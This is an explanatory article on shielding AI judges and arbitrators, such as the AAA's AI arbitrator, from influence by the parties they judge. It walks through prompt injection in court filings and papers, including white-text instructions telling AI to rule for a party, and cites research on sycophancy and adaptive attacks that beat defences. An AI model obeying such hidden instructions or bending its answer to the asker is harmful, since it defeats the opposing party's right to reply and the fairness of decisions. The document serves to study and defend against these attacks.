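# Protecting AI advisors and judges from influence by the parties they judge

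## What an AI judge reads, and who can change it

An AI judge is an AI system that evaluates, ranks, advises on or decides a matter in which someone has a stake, whether or not a human signs the result. Such systems now draft arbitration awards, summarise court filings, grade applications and advise people on their disputes. The parties are the people and organisations that gain or lose by the result, so they have an interest in influencing what the AI judge reads. Courts have long had the same problem with jurors and human judges, and responded with rules on who may speak to a decision-maker, what jurors may read and which evidence counts. The problem differs for an AI judge because nearly everything it receives is text, and the parties write much of it.

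For example, a contractor builds an extension for a homeowner and claims the $40,000 still unpaid. The homeowner refuses to pay because she says the work falls short of building standards. Both send their files to an AI judge, which may also search for the standards that apply. The contract, invoices, photographs and emails in those files form the record, which is the material the decision should rest on and which every party can see and answer. The pages the search finds belong to the record only if someone shows them to the contractor and the homeowner.

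### One text for everything

Most current AI judges run on language models, which work on a single sequence of text. The model breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats, so it writes a ruling one token at a time. It can draw on this sequence and on patterns learned in training, which are stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. The evidence and the operator's instructions are both part of the same sequence, with no separate channel for either.

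For the $40,000 dispute, the software around the model would build the sequence in roughly this order. It starts with the operator's instructions, such as to decide based on the evidence and give reasons. Then it adds the two files, converted from PDFs and scans into plain text. If the system can search, the software sends a query about building standards and pastes in what it finds, a step called retrieval. The asker's message comes last. The asker is the person who puts the question to the AI judge, and may also be a party to the dispute.

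Developers use markers to show where the operator's instructions and the user's turn begin. They train their models to give the operator's instructions more weight than the user's turn, and to treat documents as things to read rather than instructions to follow. This training strongly shapes how a model behaves but doesn't guarantee that it will keep these distinctions, because the same computation runs over every token, whoever wrote it. A sentence in the contractor's cover letter can therefore raise the odds of a certain ruling, just as a sentence from the operator can.

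Language models lack the barrier that database software can put between commands and data, because they have no separate channel for data. A well-written program sends the database its command through one channel and the customer's name through another. If a customer enters a command to delete all the files in place of his name, the database stores the command as a name and deletes nothing.

Developers cannot close the gap by teaching a model to ignore every command it finds in a document, because legal files are full of commands that matter. The building contract may require the contractor to correct defects within thirty days, or require whoever decides a dispute to apply the law of a certain state. An AI judge that ignored those sentences would decide the case wrongly. The model has to work out from context which commands bind the parties, which bind the judge, and which are one side's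 attempt to steer it. It usually succeeds when the documents were written honestly, but a party who wants it to fail can write much of the context. The markers help little because software commonly puts both sides' files into the same block, where the only signs of who wrote a page are on the page itself, in a letterhead, a signature or a file name.

### A working example: the AAA's AI arbitrator

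In arbitration, two sides agree to put their dispute to a neutral person, the arbitrator, and courts will normally enforce the decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926, is one of the largest providers, and together with its international division it trades as AAA-ICDR. It opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents, without a hearing, according to its press release *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). In mid-May 2026, *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, still described a tool for construction alone. The tool has since been extended to two-party, documents-only commercial cases, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page. It takes only claims for money and offers no binding arbitration in California, according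 to the AAA's *Release Notes* of July 2026.

Suppose the contractor files there. Neither side can force the other to take part. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the contractor pays $2,500 and states his agreement, and the homeowner has ten business days to agree or decline. If she declines, the AAA refunds the fee, and the case moves to ordinary AAA arbitration where the contract provides for it. If she agrees, the AI arbitrator makes "a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews and finalises. The AAA stresses publicly that the tool decides nothing on its own. But in the AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, its chief information officer, Diana Didia, distinguishes the tool from legal summarising tools, which leave the arbitrator's judgment alone. Because this one proposes outcomes, it is an AI judge in the full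 sense.

The contractor then has ten business days to file a statement, evidence and legal authority, the homeowner has ten to answer, and the contractor has ten more to reply. A counterclaim adds one further round. Both the AI and the human arbitrator may consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in those submissions. This is almost a closed record, in which the AI judge can read only a fixed, listed set of documents, but the system also uses retrieval to support its legal reasoning. Didia describes models confined to defined collections, so the search covers material supplied by the American Arbitration Association (AAA), not the open web. It helped that the system was built for documents-only construction disputes, which the AAA's *MAICON 2025 Highlights* describe as a "closed-universe" type. The AI judge in the $40,000 dispute is less restricted, because it may look elsewhere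 for building standards.

The system then checks its reading with the parties. Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's president, described this process in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*. A series of agents, each a model with its own task, splits the pleadings into claims, the elements each claim requires, the evidence for them and the legal framework. Each party can confirm the result or point out what is missing. In a second round, the system summarizes the whole case, with the key issues and a timeline, and the parties comment on the summaries for the human arbitrator. These checks matter because one agent's output becomes another's input, so a slanted summary at the start slants everything after it. This can happen without anyone cheating. One of the known faults in July 2026 was that a screen could wrongly show that the claimant had filed no position statement.

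The AI arbitrator also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster, and the AAA replaces that person if a party objects on grounds such as bias. The human edits the list of key issues, the system writes an analysis of each, the human comments, and the system drafts an award with brief reasons. The human may approve, edit or rewrite any of it. The final award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties can correct how the system understood their case, but they never see the issue analysis or the draft, so they can't correct its reasoning. Once the award is issued, the arbitrator may fix only clerical and arithmetical errors. In *AI Arbitration* (2026), Fulya Gorer warns that arbitrators in this position may drift from judging cases to approving drafts.

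Take-up was slow at first. When McCormack spoke to The Verge in early 2026, the AI arbitrator had one case, while the organisation that runs it handles more than half a million a year. As of March it had not issued an award, and Quinn Emanuel attributed this partly to the requirement that both sides agree to use it. That same month, Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found that many lawyers were reluctant to be the first to try it.

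This history should affect how readers interpret the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) performance figures of cases 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same speed figure and a saving of "35% or greater" in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed both to early testing. The speed figure also fits poorly with another AAA estimate, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), of 30–45 days instead of 60–75, which would be a cut of 40% or more.

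### Six routes to the decision

A party, or someone acting for one, can influence an AI judge in six ways, which differ in who writes what the judge reads and who else can see it.

| Route | Who controls it | Who can see it | In the AAA's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party's own filings | The party that files them | Both parties see the pages; the model gets the extracted text, which may differ | Submissions and exhibits |
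| Searched material | Whoever writes the pages, and the operator who chooses where to search | The operator; the parties only if the system lists its sources | Collections that the AAA defines |
| Training data | The model's developer and, at a distance, everyone whose text the developer collects | Mainly the developer | Past construction awards, on top of a general model |
| The asker's wording | The asker | The asker and the operator; the parties only if the question enters the record | The AAA's prompts, and the human arbitrator's edits and questions |
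| Private messages | The side that sends them | The sender and the AI judge | The rules exclude anything outside the submissions |
| Open argument | Each party, for its own side | Both parties | Position statements and replies |

A filing can contain both hidden instructions and open argument, which raise different worries. A hidden instruction is text placed in a document to command the AI system that reads it. Security researchers class this as a form of prompt injection, and it has already come before courts. Open argument is the part that everyone can read and answer, and it is supposed to influence the judge. The worry there is persuadability, meaning how much a judge's decision depends on who argues the case when the facts and law are the same. If the contractor wins only because it can afford a better writer than the homeowner, the result is wrong even though nobody has broken a rule.

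When an AI system searches a collection for information, someone can plant material there to change its answer, which is called retrieval poisoning. The contractor might publish a page that looks like neutral guidance on the disputed work and describes his method as standard practice. If the homeowner doesn't know the AI judge has read that page, she can't respond to it.

Neither side in a $40,000 claim could do much about the training data in time, but the data may still favour one of them. The AAA trained its system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that the system is built on OpenAI's models. Gorer points out that arbitration awards are often confidential, so the selection may be partial, and that a model could reproduce any leanings past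 arbitrators had towards certain clauses or industry practices. A homeowner who suspected such a leaning would have trouble proving it.

The wording of a question can influence an AI judge's answer, though it is easy to overlook. "Does the homeowner owe the money?" and "How much of my $40,000 will I get back?" concern the same files, but the second also reveals what the asker hopes to hear. Models show sycophancy, a tendency to shift the answer toward what the asker appears to want or believe. This can happen with human arbitrators too. The AAA's platform lets them edit the key issues and regenerate the analysis, so an arbitrator with an early hunch could get an analysis that repeats it. In other settings, the parties may never see the question. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a petitioner accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024. Bloomberg Government reported that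 a federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so the court did not rule on the practice.

Lawyers call a decision tainted when something that should not have reached the decision-maker influenced it. Hidden instructions, planted pages and private messages are clear examples. A persuasive reply brief does not taint a decision, even if the same words would do so in a private message.

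### The courtroom counterparts, and where they stop

Pretrial publicity is media coverage of a case that potential jurors see before the trial. An AI judge can encounter the equivalent in its training text and in the pages it finds by searching.

Sequestration isolates jurors from outside people and information during a trial or deliberation. A closed record does the same for an AI judge and costs far less, because switching off a search tool doesn't involve paying for lodging.

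Ex parte contact is communication about the merits of a case between one side and the decision-maker, without notice to the other side. A contractor who sends the AI judge a message that the homeowner never sees is doing what the rules forbid his lawyer to do with a human judge.

The operator of an AI judge can reset it, which a court cannot do with a juror. A court can question a juror about what she has read, and can dismiss her, but it cannot undo the effect of reading it. Reading a file doesn't change a model's weights, so unless the system stores notes between sessions, a new session starts with no trace of the old one. The operator can rerun the $40,000 dispute without the contractor's cover letter, or with the files in the opposite order, and compare the rulings. One rerun proves little, because most systems pick tokens with some randomness and the ruling may change by chance, but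 a hundred reruns cost little.

Resetting an AI judge does not remove the effects of its training data, which remain after every reset. Resetting also requires the model to stay the same, and suppliers often upgrade their models. The American Arbitration Association warns that many organisations cannot tell which models their tools run on.

Parties can also use reruns. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) sells a companion product, the Resolution Simulator, which gives a single party a non-binding simulated decision. The association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes the simulator as a separate tool for planning and settlement, but according to Quinn Emanuel, it uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI arbitrator. A contractor could run his side through it, see which arguments fail, and rewrite them before the homeowner has heard of the claim, whereas no court lets a litigant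 test a brief on the judge.

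## Instructions hidden in a party's documents

A party's own filings are its most direct way to influence an AI judge, because the party writes them and the judge has to read them. The contractor in the $40,000 dispute could add a sentence to his cover letter, in white type on the white page, telling any AI system to rule in his favor. The homeowner wouldn't see the sentence, but the AI judge would receive it as plain text like the rest of the letter.

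In 2025, Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, warned colleagues who use AI to summarise briefs that invisible instructions in a filing could bias the summary or skew a check on whether the filing follows the rules. If one side can guide the court's tool without the judge seeing it, he wrote, "the adversarial system is in trouble" (quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, 2026). Within about a year, courts in Brazil and the United States were punishing people for trying to influence AI tools this way.

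### Why a model reads what people cannot see

A PDF or Word file stores the characters of a text along with their colour, size and position. Most AI systems process the characters without this formatting. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Daniel Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the bar in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, explains that software extracts the characters and passes them to the model, and that colour and size play almost no part. Copying a whole page into a plain text editor has a similar effect, turning white words black. Some systems instead recognise the letters in an image of each page, which picks up only visible text. Sagin says that modern systems rarely do this when the file already contains text.

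The law firm Melo & Alcântara Sociedade de Advogados points out in *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais* (2026) that after text is extracted from a document, the model cannot know that a human reader never saw part of it. The firm adds that whoever produces the document controls everything in it before filing, while the judge and the opposing lawyer normally have neither a tool for inspecting the file's contents nor a duty to do so.

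The model may then obey, because a sentence in the contractor's letter can imitate the tone and form of an operator's order. But Techdirt reports that when lawyers tried hidden text on several AI models, some quickly spotted the trick and reported it, while others did not.

### Parauapebas and Connecticut

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, punished lawyers for hiding an instruction in a petition, in what Sagin calls the country's first public ruling of this kind. Their client, a worker, was claiming R$842,500 in severance, overtime and other pay. The lawyers had included a line of white text in the petition instructing artificial intelligence to contest it superficially and not challenge the documents, regardless of any other command it received.

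The line seems better suited to the opposing lawyer's AI tool than to the judge's, because contesting a petition is the defendant's job. Sagin thinks it could have affected either tool. The defendant never answered the claim, so the line had no effect. The worker won part of what he asked for.

The judge fined the two lawyers 10% of the claim, about R$84,250, which was half the legal maximum. Brazilian procedure normally leaves punishing lawyers to the bar, but the judge held that this protection does not cover a lawyer who acts as an "agent of sabotage" against the court system. He also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, so the court did not need to prove that an AI system had read the line or that the line had changed anything.

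Accounts differ on who found the hidden text. Marques's *Prompt injection* and Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* credit Galileu, an AI tool that helps Brazil's labour courts draft rulings. Sagin writes that the court noticed oddities in the document and changed the font colour to reveal the text. Both accounts may be right if Galileu flagged the document and the judge then checked it. Galileu also detected a hidden prompt in Bahia, where the labour court sanctioned a lawyer from Salvador, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

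In a Connecticut case, people found the hidden text without AI. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. The clerk had refused his request for a default against the defendant. In July 2026 he filed a motion containing white text in three-point type that told any AI model to agree with the motion and work towards reversing the refusal. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper. After the court ordered Elliott to explain, he hid more text in new filings. In one message, on the morning of the hearing, he wrote that he hoped the court couldn't see it.

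Elliott told the court that he had been auditing its AI systems, and that the later messages were a joke. He defended the audit in an email to the news site 404 Media, which Koebler (2026) quotes in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Elliott argued that either the court had no AI and nobody would ever discover the text, or it had one and he would have proved it. But the court had no AI reviewing its filings and had already discovered the text anyway. Elliott also didn't account for the defendant's lawyers, whose own AI tools might have read the motion and produced a weaker reply.

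*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length from Judge Spader's order of 6 August. Spader found that Connecticut's new AI rules didn't cover the case, because they require people to verify what an AI tool produces, such as case citations, but Elliott had tampered with the input. He relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He let the lawsuit continue but took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now file on paper.

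The order also cites a Brazilian decision, which Spader read in a Google Gemini translation and used only as an illustration. Bush and Gray name it as *Elisandro Martins de Barros v. Renato Ribeiro de Lima*, decided on 12 May, in which two lawyers were fined 10% of the claim. The date and penalty match the Parauapebas ruling, so *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* is the American ruling that cited it. Bush and Gray believe Spader's decision is the first in the United States to sanction a prompt injection aimed at an American court.

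### Brazil's Supreme Court

The first case at Brazil's Supreme Court was subtler. The court's technology office found two identical hidden passages in a filing, each more than 400 words long, under a heading that promised strong arguments for granting the appeal. They set out the lawyer's case and suggested the result, as Macia (2026) reports in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*. Much of this could have appeared in the brief as visible text. The lawyer admitted hiding the text, said his client knew nothing about it, and said he had acted out of distress that lower courts had not examined his point. On 25 September 2026 Justices Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him two minimum wages, or R$3,242. Zanin said he does not use AI in his analysis of cases.

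Five days later Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 over a hidden instruction to refuse all GPT commands, and asked federal prosecutors to consider whether the lawyer had committed a crime. An AI system that obeyed the instruction might have stopped working on the document, with no obvious benefit to the lawyer's client. According to *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026), the lawyer had denied inserting the line and said a colleague had sent him the finished document to file. A lawyer who files a colleague's work therefore has reason to check it for hidden text.

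The penalties vary widely. The Parauapebas fine was about 26 times the one Zanin and Moraes voted for, because the labour court set it as a percentage of a large claim. Action by the bar can harm a lawyer more than any of these fines. Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reported that the bar in Rondônia suspended a lawyer from practice while it investigated him. A technical note from the Minas Gerais courts, CIJMG (2026), explains that courts treat hidden commands more severely than citations invented by AI because hiding a command is deliberate, while filing an invented citation is usually careless. The note calls hiding a command procedural fraud.

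By June 2026 there were also cases in São Paulo and Paraíba, according to *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026). Such cases don't show how common the practice is, because they include only people who got caught. Several of those people had used white text, the simplest and best-documented method.

### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

The problem appeared in scientific publishing a year before it appeared in the courts. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden prompts in 17 draft papers by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries. Typical prompts were instructions to give only a positive review. One professor defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who let AI do their work. Elliott defended his audit in a similar way.

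The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest AI conferences, called such prompts scientific misconduct. They compared hiding one to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though reviewers must not take bribes. The Parauapebas judge reasoned similarly about attempts.

For its 2026 conference, ICML itself hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, telling any AI system to include certain phrases in the review. It then looked for those phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected about 500 papers submitted by reviewers it had caught. Some AI tools in everyday use in early 2026 therefore still obeyed hidden text. But these instructions were harmless, and a model might follow them more readily than an order to praise a bad paper. The results also don't show how many tools ignored them.

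### How often attacks work

Security researchers have tested AI judges more systematically, mostly on tasks such as scoring answers or choosing the better of two. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), by Songze Li and colleagues, introduced RobustJudge, a framework that tests 15 attacks against several defences. Some attacks add fixed wording to the text under evaluation. Others use a second model to rewrite the text repeatedly, keeping the changes that sway the judge. The most effective attacks included a fixed-wording method that combines several known tricks and a rewriting method called PAIR, which uses the judge's replies to guide its revisions.

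Two defences did comparatively well. One breaks the text into different tokens before the model reads it, which disrupts attacks that depend on exact wording. The other has a language model check the text for manipulation first. Robustness also depended heavily on the model and on the operator's wording of the judging instructions, so testing one AI judge may reveal little about another built on the same model. When the researchers applied RobustJudge to an Alibaba evaluation service on the PAI platform, they found previously unreported weaknesses.

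An attacker's power depends on which part of the sequence he can write. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), Narek Maloyan and Dmitry Namiot separated attacks by whoever wrote the judged content from attacks on the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. They tested five models on four tasks, with fifty prompts per condition, and found success rates of up to 73.8%. The smaller models were more vulnerable. The contractor can write only the content, and attacking the system prompt would require access to the operator's software or help from an insider. We can therefore infer little from the success rate of system prompt attacks about what he could achieve with a cover letter.

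Those tests used models that are now old, and newer ones resist better. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time when attackers had one attempt, 33.6% when they had ten, and 63% when they had a hundred. These were general attacks, not aimed at legal judging, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

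For AI judges, the rise in an attack's success rate over repeated attempts matters more than the rate on the first attempt. A party files a brief only once, but it can first test drafts on the same commercial model, or on a simulator that reasons like the real system, until one works. An operator who tests a defence against only a handful of known attacks may therefore overestimate it.

### Cleaning the file

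The first defence is to give the AI judge only what a person would see. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration, recommends this in its *Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026*. Software should record the colour, size, contrast and position of all text during extraction, use those details to separate what a reader can ordinarily see from what looks suspect, and pass only the visible text to the model. The council recommends that a separate system do this before the documents reach the one that writes summaries or drafts.

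Sagin reports that the state court in Rondônia listed conversion to plain text among its defences in 2025. Conversion alone would keep the hidden words but discard the colour and size that showed they were hidden, so any check for hidden formatting needs to come first. Brazil's national store of court data, Codex, already held about 3.6 billion documents as plain text in 2023, and Sagin expects a later audit to find hidden text there easily. An auditor would still need the original file to show that the words had been invisible.

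Spader's penalty also removes hidden text, since white text does not show on paper, but it would be difficult to apply everywhere. Bush and Gray note that the United States patent office charges applicants extra unless they file their text as Word documents, and also charges for paper. Its examiners use AI to search applications. Competitors can submit earlier publications to an applicant's file, so hidden text there may come from someone other than the applicant.

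Removing hidden text can harm honest parties. A scanned contract often has an invisible text layer that makes it searchable, and other invisible layers help blind readers. Bush and Gray therefore advise treating hidden text as a reason to look more closely. Text that passes a visibility check may still go unread. The contractor could put an instruction in an ordinary font on page 312 of an appendix, where the software would correctly class it as visible and the homeowner would probably never see it.

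### Marking and ranking the text

The operator can also label everything from the parties as material to analyse. Sagin suggests telling the model to treat the attached document as material for analysis and ignore any command in it, which he calls simple but effective. The National Council of Justice likewise wants courts to mark case files as untrusted data. Spotlighting, a stronger version, alters the document itself, for example by inserting a special character between all its words, so that the model can distinguish the party's text from the operator's at every point. Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), reported that spotlighting cut the share of attacks that succeeded from over 50% to under 2%.

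Labels show where a sentence came from, but not whether the model should apply it. The building contract has the same label as the contractor's letter, so a model that took "ignore any command" literally would disregard the contract's terms too.

Developers can instead train a model to rank its sources. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to put the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above third-party text such as web pages. They rewarded the model for following the higher-ranked source when the levels conflicted, and it also resisted some kinds of attack that were missing from its training. But this ranking only settles conflicts between instructions. The 400 hidden words at Brazil's Supreme Court were mostly argument, which could influence a model's summary without the model disobeying anyone.

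Both methods also look weaker against a determined opponent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting, with attacks adapted to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. These attackers were experts with plenty of computing power. The contractor probably lacks their skill and patience, but a large company with a hundred-million-dollar claim could hire people who have both.

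### Screening and reporting

A screening system looks for signs of manipulation in a model's input or output. A second model can flag suspicious passages in the input, as Galileu reportedly did, but it will also flag honest ones. For example, Spader's order describes Elliott's hidden commands in detail, so a lawyer who attaches it as an authority would be filing text that resembles an attack. Because of such false alarms, and because the suspect text may be evidence of misconduct, the National Council of Justice recommends against deleting it silently. Software should withhold the text from the model, record the reason and the source page, and let a person review it.

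A filter on the output can stop a summarising tool from leaking confidential data, or from writing that a claim succeeds when its job is only to summarise. The council warns that a filter is much less useful against a slanted summary, which may look impartial and contain no forbidden word. It recommends making the tool fill in fixed fields, such as the claims, the disputed points and the supporting page for each statement. The homeowner's lawyer could then check whether page 14 supports the sentence attributed to it. Omissions are harder to catch because a missing argument has no page reference.

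Many courts rely mainly on human review. According to Sagin, Mato Grosso's system, LexIA, is protected mostly by mandatory review, logs and staff training, and he found no public documentation of a filter for invisible text. The council thinks human review can become a formality where caseloads are heavy, unless reviewers can see the sources and the flagged passages. A judge who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice what a hidden instruction made the tool leave out.

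None of these defences deals well with plain, visible text written to steer a model. The contractor could open his statement with a paragraph headed "Undisputed facts", list several that the homeowner disputes, and repeat them in the wording that earlier trials showed the model favours. Cleaning leaves the paragraph in place because everyone can see it. Marking and ranking help little because the paragraph gives no orders, and a screening system strict enough to catch it would also catch much ordinary advocacy. Spader drew the legal line at concealment, writing that Elliott was free to address any AI system in visible words "that everyone could see and answer". The homeowner can object to the heading, which helps if the AI judge gives her objection proper weight.

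### A private message that stays in the file

Spader compared the hidden text to ex parte contact, asking readers to imagine a party having an automated agent secretly contact a juror during a trial. The comparison explains why concealment is wrong even when the hidden words are true, since the other side cannot answer what it does not know about. The contractor's sentence in white text deprives the homeowner of a reply, just as a private phone call to the arbitrator would.

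Hidden text is in one respect worse than a private call to a judge. The judge knows about the call and can disclose it or step aside, but a judge who relies on an AI summary may not know that anyone has tried to influence the summary.

A hidden instruction is easier to prove than a private conversation, which may leave no trace, because it remains in a document that the party filed and the opponent usually received. Koebler's publication downloaded Elliott's motions from the court's website and found the hidden text on its own. If someone has kept the original file, the homeowner could find the hidden text in the contractor's letter months after the ruling and ask for a new decision made without it.

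## What publicity before a trial does to jurors

News coverage is harder to trace than hidden text, which stays in a file where someone can find it later. By the time a trial starts, what a juror has read about it is already part of what she believes. When Aaron Burr stood trial for treason in 1807, he argued that a local newspaper had made an impartial jury impossible. The court answered that knowing about a case does not disqualify jurors unless that knowledge biases them, as Locatelli (2011) recounts in *Personal Beliefs and Public Print*. The same issue arises if an AI judge's training text mentioned one of the parties.

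### When courts find that publicity went too far

A defendant in the United States can challenge a conviction over publicity in two ways. He can show actual prejudice, meaning that members of his jury were biased. The evidence is usually what they said during voir dire, the questioning of prospective jurors. Or he can argue for presumed prejudice, meaning that the coverage was so extreme that a court should assume the jurors were biased without examining their answers.

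The leading case on actual prejudice is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961). Police and prosecutors in Indiana had announced that Leslie Irvin had confessed to six murders, and newspapers carrying such stories went to about 95% of homes in the rural county that tried him. The judge excused 268 of the 430 people called because they had fixed opinions about his guilt. Eight of the twelve who served also thought he was guilty, though each promised to be impartial. The justices threw out the conviction for that reason. But they said that requiring jurors with no preconceived notion would be "an impossible standard", and that a juror may serve if she can lay her opinion aside and decide on the evidence.

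Two years later, in *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court presumed prejudice. A sheriff in Louisiana had questioned Wilbert Rideau in jail, without a lawyer present, about a bank robbery, kidnapping and killing. A local television station broadcast the filmed confession three times, to audiences of about 24,000, 53,000 and 29,000, in a parish of 150,000 people. The Court held that these broadcasts had in effect been his trial, and it reversed the conviction without examining what the jurors had said. Justice Clark, who had written the *Irvin* opinion, dissented, pointing out that only three of the twelve jurors had seen the film and that nothing showed those three had thought Rideau guilty.

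In *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a doctor's murder conviction because reporters had taken over the courtroom during the trial and turned the jurors into celebrities. Months of hostile coverage were not enough on their own. In *Murphy v. Florida* (1975), the Court described *Irvin*, *Rideau* and *Sheppard* as trials that press coverage had "utterly corrupted", and ordinary exposure to news is not enough to overturn a conviction. In *Patton v. Yount* (1984), eight of the fourteen jurors and alternates admitted they had formed an opinion on guilt, much as in *Irvin*, but the Court upheld the conviction because four years had passed since the worst of the coverage.

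The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skilling v. United States* (2010). Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of the energy company Enron, stood trial in Houston, where thousands of people had lost their jobs when the company collapsed. The court refused to presume prejudice because Houston had more than 4.5 million potential jurors, the coverage contained nothing like Rideau's confession, over four years had passed since the bankruptcy, and the jury had acquitted Skilling on nine counts. The court gave particular weight to the acquittals, but they are weaker evidence of impartiality than they seem, since a biased jury may still acquit on counts where the evidence is weak and convict on others where a neutral jury would have hesitated.

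The court found no actual prejudice either, because the trial judge had screened the jurors carefully. He had sent 400 people a 77-question form, drafted largely by Skilling's lawyers, about their news sources, their opinions and their links to Enron. He then questioned the remaining candidates one by one. According to The Jury Expert, the majority did not decide whether good screening can rebut a presumption of prejudice, while Justice Alito thought it could.

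### What the experiments found

The courts' rule assumes that most people can set aside what they have read. Psychologists test this by giving some mock jurors damaging news stories and others neutral ones, then showing everyone the same trial. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Steblay and colleagues found that people who had read negative coverage were more likely to convict. Locatelli and two colleagues later combined 99 studies. The average correlation between negative publicity and judgments of guilt was 0.323 before mock jurors heard any evidence and 0.163 after the trial.

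If half of all jurors voted to convict, a correlation of 0.163 would mean that roughly 58% of the exposed jurors and 42% of the others did so. The earlier figure would mean about 66% and 34%. Hearing the evidence seems to remove about half the effect, though the two averages come from partly different studies. Results vary so widely that Locatelli's model predicts a new study of verdicts after a trial could find anything from a correlation of 0.55 to a moderate effect in the opposite direction.

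The effect after trial was largest when the evidence was moderately strong, leaving room for doubt. It was also larger in homicide cases than in cases about sex offences or non-violent crimes, and smaller when researchers presented the trial more realistically. Jury deliberation made no significant difference on average. A separate meta-analysis of 98 effects, *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, found that publicity favourable to the defendant lowers perceptions of guilt, so publicity can also harm the prosecution.

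Judges have often dismissed such experiments as artificial. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014), in *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?*, tried to answer this objection by following a real New York case. Three police officers were on trial over the death of Sean Bell, whom police shot the night before his wedding. Some of the coverage favoured the prosecution and some favoured the defence. The final sample included 115 New Yorkers, who had seen the normal news coverage since the shooting 14 months earlier, and 156 people in Boston, where few knew of the case. The researchers gave the Boston group selected articles two weeks before the trial. Both groups then received the testimony online in six sessions over ten weeks.

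| Group | Guilty on at least one count, after pro-prosecution coverage | Guilty on at least one count, after pro-defence coverage |
|---|---|---|
| New York, natural exposure | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Boston, articles supplied by the researchers | 62.8% | 40% |

The New York figures alone would prove little, because people who distrust the police may choose news that agrees with them. In Boston the researchers chose the articles, so the similar gap there suggests that the coverage itself had an effect. The journal version, *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014), also reports that people with more exposure tended to be more biased. The percentages compare coverage slanted in opposite directions, so the difference between one-sided coverage and no coverage would probably be smaller.

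### How a news story changes a verdict

Suppose a jury hears the $40,000 dispute, and one juror has read a local news story about the contractor's unhappy customers. She arrives with a rough account in which a careless builder cheats a homeowner. According to what psychologists call the story model, jurors build a narrative and fit new evidence into it. A photograph of a cracked wall could show bad work or ordinary settling, but she sees bad work. When the contractor testifies, she finds him less believable than she otherwise would. By the end of the trial she has several reasons to find against him, and they all seem to come from the evidence.

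A related theory, predecisional distortion, holds that once jurors lean towards one side, they distort later evidence to support it. In an experiment in *Keep Your Bias to Yourself* (Ruva and Guenther, 2017), differences in how jurors interpreted the evidence and judged the defendant's credibility helped explain the effect of publicity on guilt ratings. *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity* (Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough) found that publicity also changed jurors' emotions, including anger.

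Early stories seem to count for more. Ruva, Mayes and colleagues (2012), in *Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors' Decisions and Predecisional Distortion*, gave mock jurors eight stories over 10 to 12 days before a murder trial. Some jurors received the same favourable and unfavourable stories in different orders, and their verdicts differed.

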